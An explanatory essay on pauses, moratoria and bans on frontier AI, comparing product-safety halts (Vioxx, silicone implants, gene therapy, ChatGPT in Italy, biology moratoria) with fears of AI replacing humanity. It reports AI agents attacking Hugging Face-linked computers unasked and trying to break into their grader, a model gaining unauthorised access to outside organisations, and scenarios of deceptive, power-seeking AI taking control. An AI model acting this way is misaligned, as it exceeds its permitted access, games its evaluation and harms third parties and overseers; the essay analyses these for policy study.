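# Pauses, Moratoria and Bans on Frontier AI Development, and What They Assume About AI

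## What a pause, a moratorium and a ban are, and two pictures of AI

A pause on frontier AI development is a temporary halt to building the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The term "frontier AI" covers both these models and the work of building them. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and legislators have repeatedly called for a pause or for something longer and stricter, and by late 2026 some AI companies had begun to delay their own models. The proposals range from a delay of a few weeks at one company to a worldwide ban under a treaty.

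Governments routinely suspend drug trials when patients fall ill and ground a type of aircraft after a crash. They don't need a theory of what the drug or aircraft might one day become. Some advocates of halting frontier AI, however, think that advanced AI could take humanity's place. If the case for a halt depends on that belief, anyone who finds it far-fetched can dismiss the halt too. Otherwise, the usual grounds for stopping a dangerous product may be enough, and the debate is about evidence of particular harms.

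### Pause, moratorium and ban

A pause is a temporary halt with a stated end date or condition for ending. A moratorium is a suspension that an authority or a profession declares or agrees to, and it lasts until someone entitled to lift it does so. A ban is a prohibition with no planned end, though its text may name conditions for repeal.

Pauses, moratoria and bans differ mostly in how they end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the options for a treaty. A pause with a fixed time limit and a vote on renewal when it expires is the easiest to verify, but developers who expect no renewal can spend the pause preparing to develop AI rapidly once it ends. A moratorium might last until a council of experts certifies that the danger has fallen. This condition is closer to what the signatories care about, but it invites disputes, because a government may weigh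 mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or may be less cautious. A ban suits those who think certain levels of AI should never exist. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, the parties can end even a treaty with no exit clause if they all consent.

Signatories can also loosen a halt without ending it. If the rule caps the size of training runs, they can raise the cap in steps. Finke calls the test for raising the cap a relaxation condition, and the test for permanently ending the agreement a termination condition.

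Slowing down is different from a pause, a moratorium or a ban. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Under what he called "pacing", companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In the same essay, he said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That delay is a pause by the definition above, though only of one activity at one company. Readers may therefore learn little from whether an author accepts or rejects a word like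 "pause" unless they also know what would stop.

### Four things a halt can stop

A frontier model begins in research, where engineers look for better methods. Computers then train the model for weeks or months, adjusting it to fit a large amount of data. The long first phase of training is called pretraining, and post-training then shapes how the model behaves. The last stage is release to customers, but the company may use the finished model internally well before then, to write code or run experiments.

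A halt can apply to any of these stages, and Anthropic's announcements of November 2026 covered nearly all of them. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. It had held back full internal use of one model while testing continued, and it planned to try a two-week wait before using new frontier models to train later ones. The six-week delay shows how easily the stages are confused. CyberScoop described a delay in releasing the latest model, whereas the passage of Amodei's essay reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) is about pretraining the next one. A company can keep building models if it only delays a release, and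 it can keep selling its existing models if it only postpones pretraining.

The essay *What's in a Pause?* raised an early suspicion that a voluntary six-month pause would be a smokescreen for "keep doing everything and delay releases slightly". A pause could also stop training but leave existing models in use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes the power to restrict training from the powers to restrict post-training and inference, which is the running of a finished model. If dangerous models already exist, a halt to training comes too late, and an authority has to control who runs them.

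Rules about training usually rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers like this measure because officials can estimate it before the model exists. A typical legal threshold is 10^25 operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls an enforceable ceiling on training compute a "Compute Pause Button". But compute is only a stand-in for ability. Finke points out that models would keep improving under a cap because developers would find better data and algorithms. For that reason, the regime outlined in *The Closing Window* (2026) combines a compute ceiling with limits on research, including research on general-purpose capabilities and on spreading a training run across many sites. Halting research is by far the most intrusive option. The measures Barnett and colleagues list for it include tracking where key researchers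 are and who employs them, and monitoring their computers.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI with less and less human involvement, makes the stages harder to separate. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that it was starting to happen across the industry. Once a model does a company's research, internal use and research are the same activity, and a halt to release does not stop either.

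### AI as a product and AI as a successor

In the product framing, AI is something that firms make and sell, and the firms are responsible for its defects and harms. Amodei uses this framing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He writes that the best analogy for AI, "at least at the current stage", is to cars, airplanes or drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if badly designed. He proposes regulation modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

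Amodei does not expect the analogy to last forever. He thinks the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", a threat to humanity as a whole, and would then need harsher rules. This comparison still treats AI as a dangerous material rather than as a successor that would take humanity's place.

The successor framing is the view that advanced AI is a new kind of agent that could displace humans from control of their future. Its best-known recent statement is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and other forecasters published in 2025. In the scenario, AI becomes good enough to do its own engineering, and this recursive self-improvement accelerates progress until it produces superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The danger is that such a system has the wrong goals, because its makers specified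 them badly or because it picked up habits such as deception and power-seeking as means to an end. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of a debate in which Lifland took part, describes two endings, one in which people live alongside systems far more capable than they are and another in which "humanity faces replacement by AI". Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warn that AIs pursuing unintended goals "could disempower humanity, potentially leading to extinction".

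They list that fear under "loss of control", a term that needs a stricter definition than they give it. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' instructions in ways they cannot reliably stop. This is a weaker claim than the successor framing, since the system need not replace anyone, or be able to. Amodei's September essay describes an incident of this kind. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers connected with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, and they also tried to break into the program that was grading them. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would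 be a disaster, but an insurer or a court would recognise it as damage from a defective product. In *AI 2027*, the same failure is also an early step towards replacement. An argument that rests on loss of control can therefore belong to either picture, depending on what its author thinks would happen next.

Some people who see AI as a product do not want to halt it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, that it will spread over decades, and that it is a tool people can and should remain in control of. They call this the normal-technology view. They object that utopians and doomsayers both treat AI as "akin to a separate species". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal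 technology*, they add that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They class even limits on what companies may release as "extraordinary" in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also from the Knight Institute.

### Two ways to presuppose a successor

Any halt, from a drug recall to a superintelligence treaty, has five parts: a reason, an object (the activity that stops), a trigger that starts the halt, an exit condition and an enforcer. The exit condition is what someone must show before the halt lifts. It also determines who bears the burden of proof, since either the developer must show that the thing is safe or the authority must show that it is dangerous. The enforcer may be a regulator, a court, a group of states or the company itself.

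A proposal can presuppose the successor framing in its reasons, its rules, or both. The reasons presuppose it if the argument fails for anyone who doesn't believe that AI might displace humanity. The rules presuppose it if nobody could write or apply them without deciding which systems are possible successors.

A hypothetical law might forbid companies to carry out any training run of more than 10^26 operations until a national inspectorate lifts the halt. An inspector would apply it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. A run on 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, uses about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, which is legal, and about 1.2 × 10^26 in 180 days, which is not. The inspector can do this calculation whatever they believe about the nature of AI. One legislator might vote for the law because they fear that AI will replace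 people, and another because they fear AI-assisted cyberattacks.

| Part | Fear of replacement | Fear of cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Larger models may become agents that displace humans | Larger models may help intruders break into hospitals and banks |
| Object | Training | Training |
| Trigger | A planned run above 10^26 operations | A planned run above 10^26 operations |
| Exit condition | Evidence that systems more capable than people would stay under human control | Tests showing little help to attackers, or repairs to the software at risk |
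| Enforcer | National inspectorate | National inspectorate |

Persuading legislators that AI will never be a successor to humanity would remove the reason to prohibit training for those who fear replacement, but not for those who fear cyberattacks. The cyberattack argument, however, needs evidence that attackers would gain more from powerful models than defenders would, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. It also needs to explain why blocking release would not be enough. Barnett and colleagues argue that once a powerful model's weights, the numbers that make it up, reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very hard, so it may be safer not to train the model at all. Those who fear replacement can argue for the same rule more directly, because a system able to displace humanity might do so before it is released.

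The reasons for a restriction tend to enter its rules through the exit condition. Inspectors can test whether a model helps a burglar break into a bank's network, but to certify that a system cleverer than its makers would remain obedient, they would need a theory of how such agents behave. A law that requires this certification therefore assumes something close to the successor framing, even if its compute threshold is simple. A cruder law could make that assumption from the start by forbidding "any system capable of ending human control of the future". Inspectors would have to decide which systems those are before they could apply it, even if every legislator had voted for it out of fear of cyberattacks. A ban on superintelligence might or might not make the same assumption, depending on how it defines the term, since testers can measure ability on a list of tasks regardless of what they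 think a system with that ability would do.

Real proposals seldom have only one reason. Barnett and colleagues give four for a single halt: loss of control, misuse, war between states, and the concentration of power. If loss of control is removed, the other three reasons still stand, but they may support a shorter halt, or one on release instead of training. Finke argues that states can sign the same cap for different reasons, but they have to agree on which danger it was meant to reduce to judge accurately when it is safe to raise it.

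## How regulators halt drugs, devices and an AI product

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the company must supply the evidence. Congress made drug makers show safety in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress also made them show that a drug works. If the trials leave either in doubt, the drug stays off the market, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

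### The steps from first trial to withdrawal

The FDA's control over a drug begins well before approval, when a company first wants to give it to people. The company files an investigational new drug application and may start its trial 30 days later unless the FDA objects. The FDA formally objects by issuing a clinical hold, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 312.42 Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend an ongoing one.

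The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists grounds for putting an early trial on hold, including an unreasonable and significant risk of injury, unqualified investigators, and a misleading briefing document for the doctors involved. The agency can also impose a hold if the application lacks enough information to assess the risk. For later and larger trials, it can also do so if the study design clearly cannot meet its objectives. Some of the agency's examples are mundane, such as animal data that do not support the planned dose, or a plan to give every volunteer the drug at the same time when it might cause a sudden reaction.

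During a hold, no new patient may receive the drug, and patients already in the trial normally have to stop taking it unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The FDA usually tries to settle the problem with the company before imposing a hold. It can impose the hold by telephone, but must send the company a written explanation within 30 days. The company must respond to every deficiency in that letter, and the FDA reviews the response within another 30 days. The trial may not proceed until the FDA notifies the company that it can.

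Once a drug is on sale, most removals are recalls, in which the company takes back or corrects the product, either on its own initiative or at the FDA's request. The FDA ranks recalls by danger, from Class I, where serious injury or death is reasonably likely, to Class III, where harm is unlikely. It can order a recall of a medical device that would probably cause serious harm, but it has long lacked that power for most drugs. Companies usually comply with a request anyway, because the FDA can go to court to seize the goods or start to withdraw the approval.

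Withdrawing an approval is slower. The drug statute, in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), lists grounds that include new evidence about safety, a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works, and an untrue statement in the application. The company gets notice and the chance of a hearing before the withdrawal. But if the responsible cabinet secretary finds an "imminent hazard to the public health", the secretary can suspend the approval at once, and the company gets an expedited hearing afterwards under the eCFR's *§ 314.150 Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*.

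Secretaries have used this emergency power very rarely. Joseph Califano invoked it in July 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a deadly build-up of acid in the blood. He still allowed about 90 days before general sale ended, so that doctors could move patients to other treatments. Halting a product that people depend on also harms people, and regulators plan for that harm.

### Vioxx: a defect that only a trial could show

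The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. The following year, a Merck trial in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis found four to five times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart. Because the trial had no placebo group, it could not show whether Vioxx was harmful or naproxen was beneficial. The FDA and Merck then negotiated over the wording of the label, which did not include the new cardiovascular information until April 2002.

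The answer came from APPROVe, a trial testing whether Vioxx could prevent the return of colorectal adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Researchers randomly assigned 2,586 people with a history of these growths to take 25 milligrams of Vioxx or a placebo daily for a planned three years. Bresalier and colleagues reported the cardiovascular results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2005. In the Vioxx group, 46 people had a confirmed event such as a heart attack or stroke over 3,059 patient-years, a rate of 1.50 per 100 patient-years. In the placebo group, 26 people had one over 3,327 patient-years, a rate of 0.78. The relative risk was 1.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11. Bresalier and colleagues wrote that the difference in risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment, but a 2006 correction removed that claim.

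The difference is about seven extra events a year per 1,000 people taking the drug. No doctor could have noticed it, because heart attacks are common at the age when people take painkillers for arthritis. Only a comparison with a control group revealed it, after the drug had been on sale for five years.

The trial's outside safety board recommended stopping it early. Merck told the FDA on 27 September 2004 and announced a worldwide withdrawal of Vioxx three days later, when about two million people were taking it. The FDA did not order the withdrawal. In February 2005 its advisers voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market, but Merck never brought it back, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits. Like regulation, the threat of such payments gives firms a reason to withdraw unsafe products, but only if they can be sued and have the money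 to pay. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes and further safety studies after a drug is approved.

### Silicone implants: a halt for lack of evidence

Silicone breast implants reached the American market in the early 1960s, before the FDA had authority to approve devices. Congress gave it that authority in 1976 but let makers keep selling existing devices without submitting evidence until the agency asked for it. The FDA asked in 1991, and the manufacturers applied that summer. In November an advisory panel found the safety data inadequate but recommended keeping the implants available while the companies collected more.

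On 6 January 1992 the FDA commissioner, David Kessler, called for a voluntary moratorium on silicone breast implants. He asked manufacturers to stop distributing them and surgeons to stop using them until an advisory panel could examine new information. In April the FDA replaced the moratorium with a restriction that allowed women to receive silicone implants only within clinical studies, mainly for reconstruction after breast cancer surgery. Saline-filled implants remained on sale.

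Kessler defended the decision in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that June. The FDA had not found that the implants caused disease, but Kessler argued that the law did not require it to, because the manufacturers had to show that the implants were safe and had not done so. Marcia Angell, then the journal's executive editor, answered in the same issue that the agency was being paternalistic. Many women valued the implants, and Angell thought the FDA had weighed an unproven risk too heavily against a benefit that only the women could judge.

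The most serious fear was that leaking silicone caused diseases of the connective tissue and immune system. A 1994 Mayo Clinic study found no association, and an Institute of Medicine committee reached the same conclusion in 1999. But the committee found that ruptures, painful hardening and repeat operations were common. In November 2006 the FDA approved two companies' implants for reconstruction in women of any age and for enlargement in women aged 22 or over. It required the makers to follow tens of thousands of recipients for ten years.

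The restriction lasted more than 14 years, well after the original fear had weakened. Lawsuits were partly responsible, since they drove Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, into bankruptcy in 1995. The condition for lifting the restriction also mattered. A regulator that puts the burden of proof on the maker does not have to lift a halt when fears fade, and if the maker has no money or reason to collect the data, the product stays off the market. Critics of AI pauses could fairly cite this case, though supporters could answer that the companies had sold the devices for three decades without doing the studies.

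### Gene therapy: stopping development

In the late 1990s doctors at the Necker hospital in Paris began treating boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency, an inherited disorder that leaves a child almost without an immune system. They removed blood stem cells from each boy's bone marrow, used a modified retrovirus to insert a working copy of the missing gene, and returned the cells. Most of the boys developed functioning immune systems. Between two and three years after treatment, two of them developed leukaemia. The virus had inserted the gene close to another gene, LMO2, which can drive cancer when switched on in blood cells.

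After the first case, in 2002, the FDA stopped the closely related American trials. On 14 January 2003, after learning of the second, it put on hold all 27 active US trials that used retroviral vectors to insert genes into blood stem cells. None of their products was on sale. Many of the trials used different genes to treat different diseases, but they all used the technique suspected to be at fault.

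An advisory committee met at the end of February, and in April the FDA began to let trials resume case by case, weighing the risk of leukaemia against the patients' other options. A bone marrow transplant was a good alternative for a child with a matched donor, but a child without one might die. More leukaemia cases followed in the French trial, and in 2005 the agency again suspended several American studies. Researchers meanwhile redesigned the vectors to make them less likely to switch on neighbouring genes.

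The episode shows that product law can halt development as well as sale. It also shows that a regulator can stop a whole class of work by naming its technical features, much as a compute threshold would for AI training. An agency with authority over each trial ordered this halt, whereas biologists have agreed to research moratoria among themselves. The clinical hold stopped doctors from treating people, but laboratories could keep altering viruses and testing them in animals, which they needed to do before trials could resume.

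### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT by imposing an immediate temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of the personal data of people in Italy. The order came eight days after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training powerful AI. It contained nothing about the future of humanity, although the timing made it look related to the letter.

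Its immediate trigger was a data breach on 20 March. The Garante said in a statement reprinted by VareseNews (2023) that the breach had exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. It also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting such data in bulk to train its models. The Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the same case, restates two further grounds. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, which made the processing of their data inaccurate. The service also had no filter to check users' ages, although OpenAI meant it for people over 13.

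All of these were alleged breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Garante limited processing under Article 58(2)(f) and gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done to comply. The order did not mention access to the chatbot, but IRIS Legal Observations reports that OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. People in other countries could still use ChatGPT, and the order did not require OpenAI to stop developing new models.

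The two sides met by video on 5 April, and six days later the Garante set out the way back. The Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures, and the authority would suspend its order once OpenAI had completed the first seven, which were due by 30 April. OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data to train and run the service, and show it to Italian users before they registered or returned;
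- let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data;
- offer a way to correct false personal information, or to erase it if correction was technically impossible;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
- ask Italian users their age and turn away those who said they were under 18.

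The two remaining measures had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for verifying users' ages properly by 31 May. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands* (2023).

These conditions were modest for a halt that made headlines worldwide. The Garante did not require retraining, and it did not ask OpenAI to prove that ChatGPT had stopped inventing facts about people, which the company could not have done. An official could check each of the seven measures by visiting the website or reading the privacy notice, which largely explains why the halt lasted only 29 days. But the Garante also questioned the legal basis for using people's data in training, and therefore whether OpenAI had been entitled to build the product the way it did.

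The inquiry continued after the service returned. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. According to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante found, among other things, that OpenAI had not proved it had identified a legal basis for training before training began. The burden of proof was again on the maker, because the GDPR requires whoever processes personal data to be able to demonstrate compliance.

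The Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an established base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority for cross-border data processing. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base on 15 February 2024, after the Garante had opened its formal sanctions case but before it reached a decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by that date. The court held instead that the whole case should have moved to Ireland. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* notes that authorities elsewhere in Europe had already sent their files there.

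The ruling did not annul the emergency halt of 2023. The Garante could act alone then because OpenAI had no recognised European base, but doing so would be harder now. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, explains that once a company has such a base, a national authority keeps its jurisdiction only over purely local infringements or for urgent measures under Article 66 of the GDPR. A second Italian halt would probably have to be an urgent measure.

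### The European power to recall a model

The Garante had to treat a chatbot as a processor of personal data because Europe had no law about AI models as such. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, supplied one. Article 93 covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. For the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", the Commission can make the provider's commitments binding and close the matter if the commitments are adequate.

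A provider that fails to carry out a requested measure faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The reasons for acting are also broad. The European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address, including loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical or biological incidents. EU lawmakers have therefore put loss of control into what is essentially a product safety law, which an official can apply without believing that a model could replace humanity.

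The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, when asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

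The Commission has not gone that far. It questioned OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December 2026, and formal investigations could open that month.

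### Where the product model strains

| Halt | Reason | What stops | Trigger | Exit condition | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx, 2004 | Heart attacks and strokes | Sale | APPROVe results | None set | Merck |
| Silicone implants, 1992 | Safety unproven | Sale, and use outside studies | Inadequate data from makers | Adequate data from makers | FDA |
| Gene-therapy trials, 2003 | Leukaemia | Treating people with one technique | Second case in France | FDA review, trial by trial | FDA |
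| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Unlawful use of personal data | Processing data of people in Italy | Data breach | Seven measures | Garante |
| Article 93, not yet used | Breach of duties or systemic risk | Supply of a model in the EU | Commission's judgment that a halt is necessary | None in the article | European Commission |

A regulator typically has a named product, evidence of a defect, a responsible firm, and a known way for the product to return to the market. Only the responsible firm or sponsor appears in every row of the table. In 2003 the FDA stopped a technique rather than a single product, and it restricted implants because evidence of their safety was missing, not because it had found the suspected disease. Ordinary product law therefore offers a precedent for halting an AI model before it has hurt anybody, but the precedent depends on a statute that puts the burden of proof on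 the maker. Without such a statute, an authority has to wait for evidence of harm like the APPROVe results.

A regulator that waits for evidence of harm may never get it, because the method used for Vioxx requires many similar events, spread over thousands of users and compared with a control group. That method would suit harms such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. It is useless for a single very large accident, which provides no comparison group and perhaps leaves no opportunity to correct the product. For that kind of danger, the useful part of drug law is the FDA's power to refuse a trial because it knows too little.

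Recall is another weak point. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can withdraw it more completely than any drug, which patients may still have at home. But some companies publish their models' weights, which anyone can then download and copy. The AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use, and a developer can't do any of these to a copy on someone else's computer. The nearest medical parallel is the breast implants of 1992. Around a million American women already had them, and the FDA could only stop new operations and advise those women. Published weights, unlike implants, can also be copied. Because a recall can't work after publication, the authority needs the power to block release and some evidence to justify using it.

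Harm can also occur before a company has sold anything. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape. According to Bot Mutiny's account of that reporting, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replies that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, and the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

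Even if the Commission wins that argument, it could step in only after an escape, whereas the FDA can refuse a risky trial in advance. Product regulation could give an AI authority the same power. A rule requiring companies to get permission before testing autonomous agents on internet-connected machines would be close to a clinical trial application. However, the people put at risk by a drug trial have agreed to take part, and Hugging Face had not.

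Product regulation is harder to apply to training a model than to releasing one. A clinical hold does not stop laboratory work, because a compound in a flask does not expose any patients, and a model in training may seem just as contained. If the model is dangerous only once customers or criminals have it, product law supports blocking its release and securing its weights but gives little reason to forbid training. The product-law case for stopping training is stronger if the model can reach outside computers during training or testing, or if its developers cannot keep thieves from copying the weights.

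## Research moratoria in biology

Biologists have several times stopped research that was years away from producing anything to sell. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) relies on this record to call for a six-month pause in AI training. It lists human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics as technologies that society has paused, and does not mention drug recalls, which apply to products already on sale. If scientists stopped such work without fearing a successor to humanity, stopping research before any product exists does not require that fear.

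### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut out a piece of one organism's DNA, join it to another's and copy the combined DNA inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Laboratories copied DNA in *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so other scientists warned that bacteria carrying SV40 DNA might escape and give people cancer. Berg later recalled putting the experiments off until he could be sure there was no risk.

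In April 1974, after the National Academy of Sciences asked for advice, Berg met seven colleagues in Massachusetts to discuss the wider danger. Some of them doubted they had any right to tell others what not to study. Peterson explains in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010) that they also had no precedent. The closest example was a 1940 agreement among physicists to stop publishing nuclear results that might help Germany build a bomb.

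In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter urged only care with a much larger set of experiments, which put animal DNA into bacteria, because the signatories could not agree on how dangerous those experiments were.

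The signatories admitted they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the halt to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. They also called for an international meeting, and for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

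No law backed the request, but *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that scientists universally observed it. Many had practical reasons to comply. NIH funded the vast majority of this research and could withhold its money, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the same experiments. One company that sold DNA-cutting enzymes enclosed a notice that buyers were not to use them for the deferred work.

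About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most were molecular biologists, some of them from companies such as Merck and General Electric. Peterson describes a tense debate in which some scientists were reluctant to call any experiment hazardous in case the moratorium became permanent, while others feared that governments would ban the work if scientists looked careless. Berg thought a proposal to grade experiments by risk and require stricter precautions for the riskier ones changed the course of the debate. The biologist Sydney Brenner also suggested breeding "disarmed" bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

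Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead under four levels of containment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes these levels, which ranged from lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench to airlocks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Participants also agreed to defer some experiments, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins.

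NIH then wrote detailed guidelines. When an early draft looked weaker than the Asilomar terms, 48 biologists signed a protest. NIH (1976) released the final version that June, and it was stricter than those terms. For some experiments it required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines bound only NIH's own laboratories and those it funded, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily.

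*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) traces how NIH soon loosened its strict rules as evidence came in. A 1978 revision added a procedure for further changes. In January 1980 NIH relaxed the containment rules for many experiments with K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. Congress considered several bills in the same years, including proposals for a total moratorium pending a risk assessment, but passed none.

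By 1995 scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health. They concluded that the people who had seen no danger in 1974 were right. Even if the moratorium was a mistake, as a critic could argue, it delayed most experiments by at most about two years, since Peterson dates the return to work to the guidelines of mid-1976. The FDA's restriction on silicone implants lasted seven times as long. Unlike the implant makers, the biologists had strong reasons to end their halt quickly, and they could do so by improving containment before they knew how large the risk was.

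### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, often to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. Two groups altered H5N1 bird flu until it passed through the air between ferrets. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* recounts how the outcry in 2012 led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research. In the summer of 2014, officials disclosed that US federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cites such incidents as the reason the US government then paused funding for some of this research.

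On 17 October 2014 the U.S. government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). It only asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop. Scientists could still study natural strains, and an agency head could exempt work that was urgent for public health or national security. According to ASPR, the federal preparedness office, NIH at first wrote to researchers on 18 projects. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them.

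The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy. Officials expected this to take less than a year, but it took more than three. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a panel to weigh the risks and benefits of any proposal that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. By early 2019 the panel had approved projects by both groups behind the ferret experiments. Scientists still disagreed about whether that work was worth the risk, but ending the pause had required only a procedure for deciding.

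COVID-19 revived the dispute because some people suspect that the virus came from a laboratory. The US government wrote broader review rules in 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* links them to concern about US-funded experiments in Wuhan. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Two days later NIH refused to consider new grants for it, and in June the agency announced that it would suspend existing ones, as Reason (2025) reported.

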